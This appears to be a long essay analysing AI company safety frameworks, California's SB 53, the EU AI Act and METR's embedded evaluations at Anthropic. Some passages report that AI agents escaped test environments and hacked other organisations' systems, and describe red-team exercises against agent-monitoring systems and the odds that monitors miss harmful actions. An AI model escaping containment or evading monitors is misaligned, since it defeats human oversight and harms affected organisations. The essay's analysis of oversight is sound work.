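| Rising waivers | No known use of the competitor clause | Narrow interpretations, which need no waiver |
| More decisions per reviewer | Unknown | The number of alerts and of people handling them |
| Vacancies | Disputed | How much staff time goes to catastrophic risks |
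| Later publication | Not for GPT-6 Astra | When OpenAI finished its tests |
| More redaction | Unknown | The internal reports behind the published ones |
| The decision-maker is also the judge | Yes, with some outside checks | Whether an objection has changed a decision |

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the best evidence that the framework works, although the break-in at Hugging Face also contributed to the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference the company had already begun "consciously slowing down research" to improve security. Days later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

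OpenAI also left the threshold unchanged as Astra approached it, then confirmed that the model had crossed it. That is the opposite of moving the goalposts, the phrase the Future of Life Institute's reviewers used about pause promises at OpenAI and three other companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The rewrite OpenAI announced 11 days after its first warning about Astra could still change this judgement. OpenAI said that on 28 August it restarted the large training run it had been holding back, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

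Zhu found that 30 of the 32 material changes that OpenAI's 2025 revision made to existing promises weakened them. Including additions, Zhu counted 42 material changes, of which OpenAI's 12-item log clearly identified only 18. The log did not mention that a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" had become a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. Yet British and American government testers still had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI's practice on government access seems better than its wording suggests.

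Staffing is harder to assess. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied this to The Next Web, saying that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Under either account, specialists could be working inside other teams. That might bring their warnings closer to the engineers who can act on them, but it might also leave nobody with a view of all the risks together. The slowdown came after the reported change, so the reorganisation did not stop OpenAI from acting, but the company has not said who decided to slow down.

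It is also unclear how many alerts staff must handle. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is strict if such alerts are rare, but if dozens arrive every day, staff may get used to dismissing them. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many it receives.

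OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra, the year's most important release, came out. The model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) lists later changes by date, so readers can follow what OpenAI added. But they can't compare the card with the internal reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviews, so they can't tell how much the company withheld.

Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's leadership can accept the remaining risk of a release even without the advisory group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review such a decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These checks make it harder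 for managers to be the only judges of their own work, but the framework still leaves the decision inside the company.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's board committee has ever intervened in a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told reporters in 2025 that it could request delays until a model had the right protections. According to Fortune (2025), he declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. To use the calculation above, outsiders would need to know how many releases the committee had reviewed and how many it had delayed or changed. To allow for deterrence, they would also need to know what OpenAI's staff fixed before the committee met.

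## What keeps a safeguard working

If OpenAI published how many releases its board committee had delayed, outsiders could judge whether the committee works. Publishing that number wouldn't help with an outdated threshold or a regulator with no staff, because a remedy has to address the reason a safeguard fails.

| How the safeguard weakens | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Thresholds that update automatically | Finding a measure that interested parties can't manipulate |
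| Conversion | Precise terms, and an outsider who settles disputes | Precise terms go out of date |
| Layering | Expiry dates for exceptions, and new texts that name the promises they replace | An expiry date on the safeguard itself helps its opponents |
| Unannounced rewriting | Published reasons and a marked-up copy | The owner can still make the change |
| Withholding | Money and appointments that arrive unless someone stops them | Whoever runs the body may not use them |
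| Compliance on paper | Audits that test results | Auditors need access, and can miss rare failures |

An outsider with the authority to interpret a commitment probably protects it from conversion more than its wording does. The Federal Reserve's critics could go to court, while nobody with authority has settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A company could name an arbitrator in its safety framework and accept that person's interpretation until it published a new version of the framework. But it would lose some control over its release dates, so it has little reason to volunteer.

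Expiry dates work best on exceptions to a safeguard, because an agency has to argue again for a waiver that lapses after a year. If the safeguard itself expires, its opponents can just wait. Anyone drafting a new pledge should also state which older promises it replaces. One sentence in the September 2026 White House accord could have settled whether the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models still binds the six companies that signed.

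Default appointments already exist in American government. When a senior agency post becomes vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 usually lets the deputy fill it temporarily, but the Act excludes members of independent boards. Congress could instead have let the privacy board's quorum shrink as members left. The one remaining Republican could then have opened investigations alone, so the board would have kept working but would no longer have been bipartisan.

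A protected budget can also fail if an official has to request it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. But its director has to request the money, and can leave the bureau without funds by not asking. If the payment arrived automatically, a hostile director would have to refuse it openly.

Outcome audits are less common than audits of paperwork, but AI companies have begun to allow them. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, did the same at OpenAI. METR reported new vulnerabilities from both exercises.

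Even a perfect score on such a test can leave open a miss rate that is too high. If monitors catch all 30 harmful actions that testers plant, they probably don't miss as many as one in ten, because monitors with that miss rate would catch all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time. But monitors that miss one in a hundred would catch all 30 about 74 per cent of the time, and that miss rate could still be far too high.

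### Inflation indexing as a model

Galvin and Hacker conclude that drift is most likely when politics is polarised, veto points are numerous and provisions for automatic updating are weak. Drafters have most control over the last of these. Their standard tool is inflation indexing:

new amount = old amount × (price index now ÷ price index then)

American public pensions show what changes when a commitment takes effect automatically. Congress used to vote on each increase, so people who wanted smaller pensions only had to block the next vote. In 1972 it passed a law tying pensions to consumer prices, and automatic increases began in 1975. A government office publishes the price index and the pension agency applies the formula on a fixed date, so opponents of an increase now have to change the law to stop it.

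The first formula mistakenly compensated many future pensioners for inflation twice, and Congress had to correct it in 1977. An automatic rule can contain mistakes, so somebody still needs the power to correct it.

The $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 would be easy to index to inflation. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, it would rise to about $672 million after ten years and keep covering companies of the same real size. Computing-power thresholds are much harder to index, because no official statistic tracks how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. A legislature could instead let a regulator's yearly recommendation take effect unless legislators voted it down, so updating the rule would not require them to act.

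### Which reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major American reforms after Congress passed them. Each was meant to benefit the general public at the expense of well-organised groups, and AI oversight is in roughly the same position. He found that passing a reform did little to ensure it would last. Reforms tended to last when they broke up the old coalition or the institutions that had served it, and when people made investments that depended on the new rules.

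The 1978 law that deregulated US airlines phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes. By the time the board closed at the end of 1984, airlines had rebuilt their networks around large hub airports. Anyone who wanted to restore the old system would have had to recreate an agency and persuade the airlines to abandon those networks.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and removed many special exemptions. But Congress kept its power to grant new ones, lobbyists still had reason to ask for them, and few organised groups depended on a simple tax code. New exemptions accumulated over the following years. Farm subsidies returned faster. A 1996 law replaced payments linked to crop prices with payments set in advance, which were due to shrink. When prices fell, Congress voted emergency aid, and in 2002 it restored price-linked support.

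Patashnik studied a small number of American cases, so his findings may not apply to every case. They suggest that an AI safeguard is more likely to last once people have built systems or jobs around it. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections have software and staff behind them, whereas its pause commitment existed only as a sentence in a document. Outside auditors could also become a constituency for oversight, although they would benefit from more audits whether or not the audits were any good.

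### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 combines several of these remedies. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This makes unexplained rewriting illegal, but a company can still weaken the text, and it can do so before a release and explain the change afterward. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under a 30-day rule, a company that did the same could wait until three weeks after the release to explain itself.

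Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The National Law Review adds that large developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months.

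The definition of an incident covers loss of control over a model only if that loss causes death or bodily injury. A break-in by an AI agent that hurts nobody may therefore fall outside the duty, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

In most of the older cases, insiders saw the warning signs first, so the whistleblower rules may matter as much as the published documents. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers can't stop covered employees from disclosing information, openly or anonymously, if the employees reasonably believe the company is endangering the public or breaking the law. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal costs, according to Latham & Watkins. But legislators dropped contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

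The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to missing documents and false statements as well as to breaches of a framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue, so the fine is unlikely to deter companies unless violations multiply. A public finding that a company broke its commitments could harm it more than the fine.

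As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53, and his November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. This is weak evidence of how well SB 53 works, because the first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Developers may have been filing reports all year and changing their behaviour as a result, or they may have had almost nothing they had to report.

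### Why punishing broken promises rewards vague ones

Suppose two companies both test their models every five months. One has promised to test every three months and the other to test "regularly". Only the first has broken its promise, although the public is equally safe with either. A lawyer would advise the first company to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

Companies' frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, but the law gives companies another reason to keep them vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even about actions as serious as pausing development. They also point out that it is legally unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53. A prosecutor with limited time will probably avoid a case that depends on the meaning of "as appropriate".

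Raising the fines would give companies more reason to keep their frameworks vague. It would work better to require by law that each framework name a measurable threshold, the action that follows and the person responsible. Legislators could draw these terms from existing frameworks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent on Stelling and colleagues' scale, three times the median, so companies' frameworks together already contain much of what the scale measures.

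Penalties could also distinguish between missing a target and hiding the miss. In its first year under its policy, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and disclosed the delay. A fine for the delay would have encouraged other companies to avoid committing to deadlines, but a fine for concealing it would not. California's November 2026 recommendations for baseline standards would go further, because the state would no longer enforce only the promises that companies choose to make.

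### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union relies less on companies' own wording. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which sets criteria for the safety frameworks they must send to the EU's AI Office.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

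The first test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they tested and contained their models.

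Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover this conduct, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. On their reading, an unreleased model that breaks out during a test is still a research project, and the provider's duties begin only when it sells the model or puts it to use. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, which is to let researchers run experiments without first needing a compliance department.

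The Commission could reply in at least two ways. First, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a stranger's server is part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and the companies can answer that they never intended their agents to leave the laboratory. Second, the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that arise from development, which would make little sense if the law excluded everything before release. The companies could answer that this duty applies only to models already on the market.

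If a court accepted the lawyers' argument, the Commission could evaluate and restrict finished products but would have little power over the stage when these break-ins happened. That gap would have been in the Act from the start, and Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law to close it.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside evaluator who works inside the company could see what happens before release without waiting for a court. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

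METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

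These terms are better than those of most earlier arrangements:

| METR's work | What a company could do to the text | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with several companies, February to March 2026 | Redact non-public information, or leave without anyone being told | Its conclusions, without company approval |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's summary | That Anthropic had edited it |
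| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether its findings depended on them |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Redact information in fixed categories | Whether it considers a redaction justified |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". For the Opus 5.5 test, METR (2026) said it drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic's edits.

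The November assessment shows how much a right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's right to redact was wider here than the one it had described in October. METR began the assessment in August, so an older agreement may have applied, but neither organisation appears to have said so.

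Readers still learned a good deal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or three. METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which differed from the public one in a way that only someone with both documents could have noticed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it said that a speed-up above that factor was plausible.

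METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended stock market filing that it had met its AI research threshold. The company gave other reasons for the declaration, so the timing doesn't prove that METR persuaded it. An earlier review had a clearer effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and expected the company to update the public text.

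SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke their access at any time. The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic compares METR's team to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one kind of pressure, but METR still can't do the work without the access that companies grant it.

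The six evaluators may also lack whistleblower protection under SB 53, because they work in Anthropic's offices but METR employs them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would address the strongest part of Gyges's criticism.

### Restrictions that cost a company something

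In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, about two months later, but Anthropic sent some requests to a weaker model, which made the product less useful to some paying customers.

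A company can gain from saying that its product is too powerful to sell, so the announcement alone proves little. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. The restriction therefore responded to a real change in capability, even if it also brought Anthropic publicity.

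Anthropic's written policy had little to do with its decision to hold back a model that was good at hacking. Version 3.0 had dropped the references to cyber operations two months earlier, as Williams and Freund noted, and nothing in its list of dangerous capabilities required the company to withhold such a model. Anthropic's leaders judged that they should, but critics could not have cited a broken promise if the company had released it.

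The written policy had more effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections that the policy had described in advance. Anthropic still had to use judgement, because it applied the protections as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra also required judgement, since staff first had to decide to treat an uncertain result as possibly Critical.

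In both of those cases the text specified what the company would do and people decided when to do it, but with Mythos people had to decide both. That worked in April 2026, but it depended on who was in charge and how much commercial pressure they were under. A company can make such a decision easier to repeat by writing down afterwards which test results led to it and what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. If a later model produced similar results, the company's leaders would then have to follow the precedent or explain why they had not.
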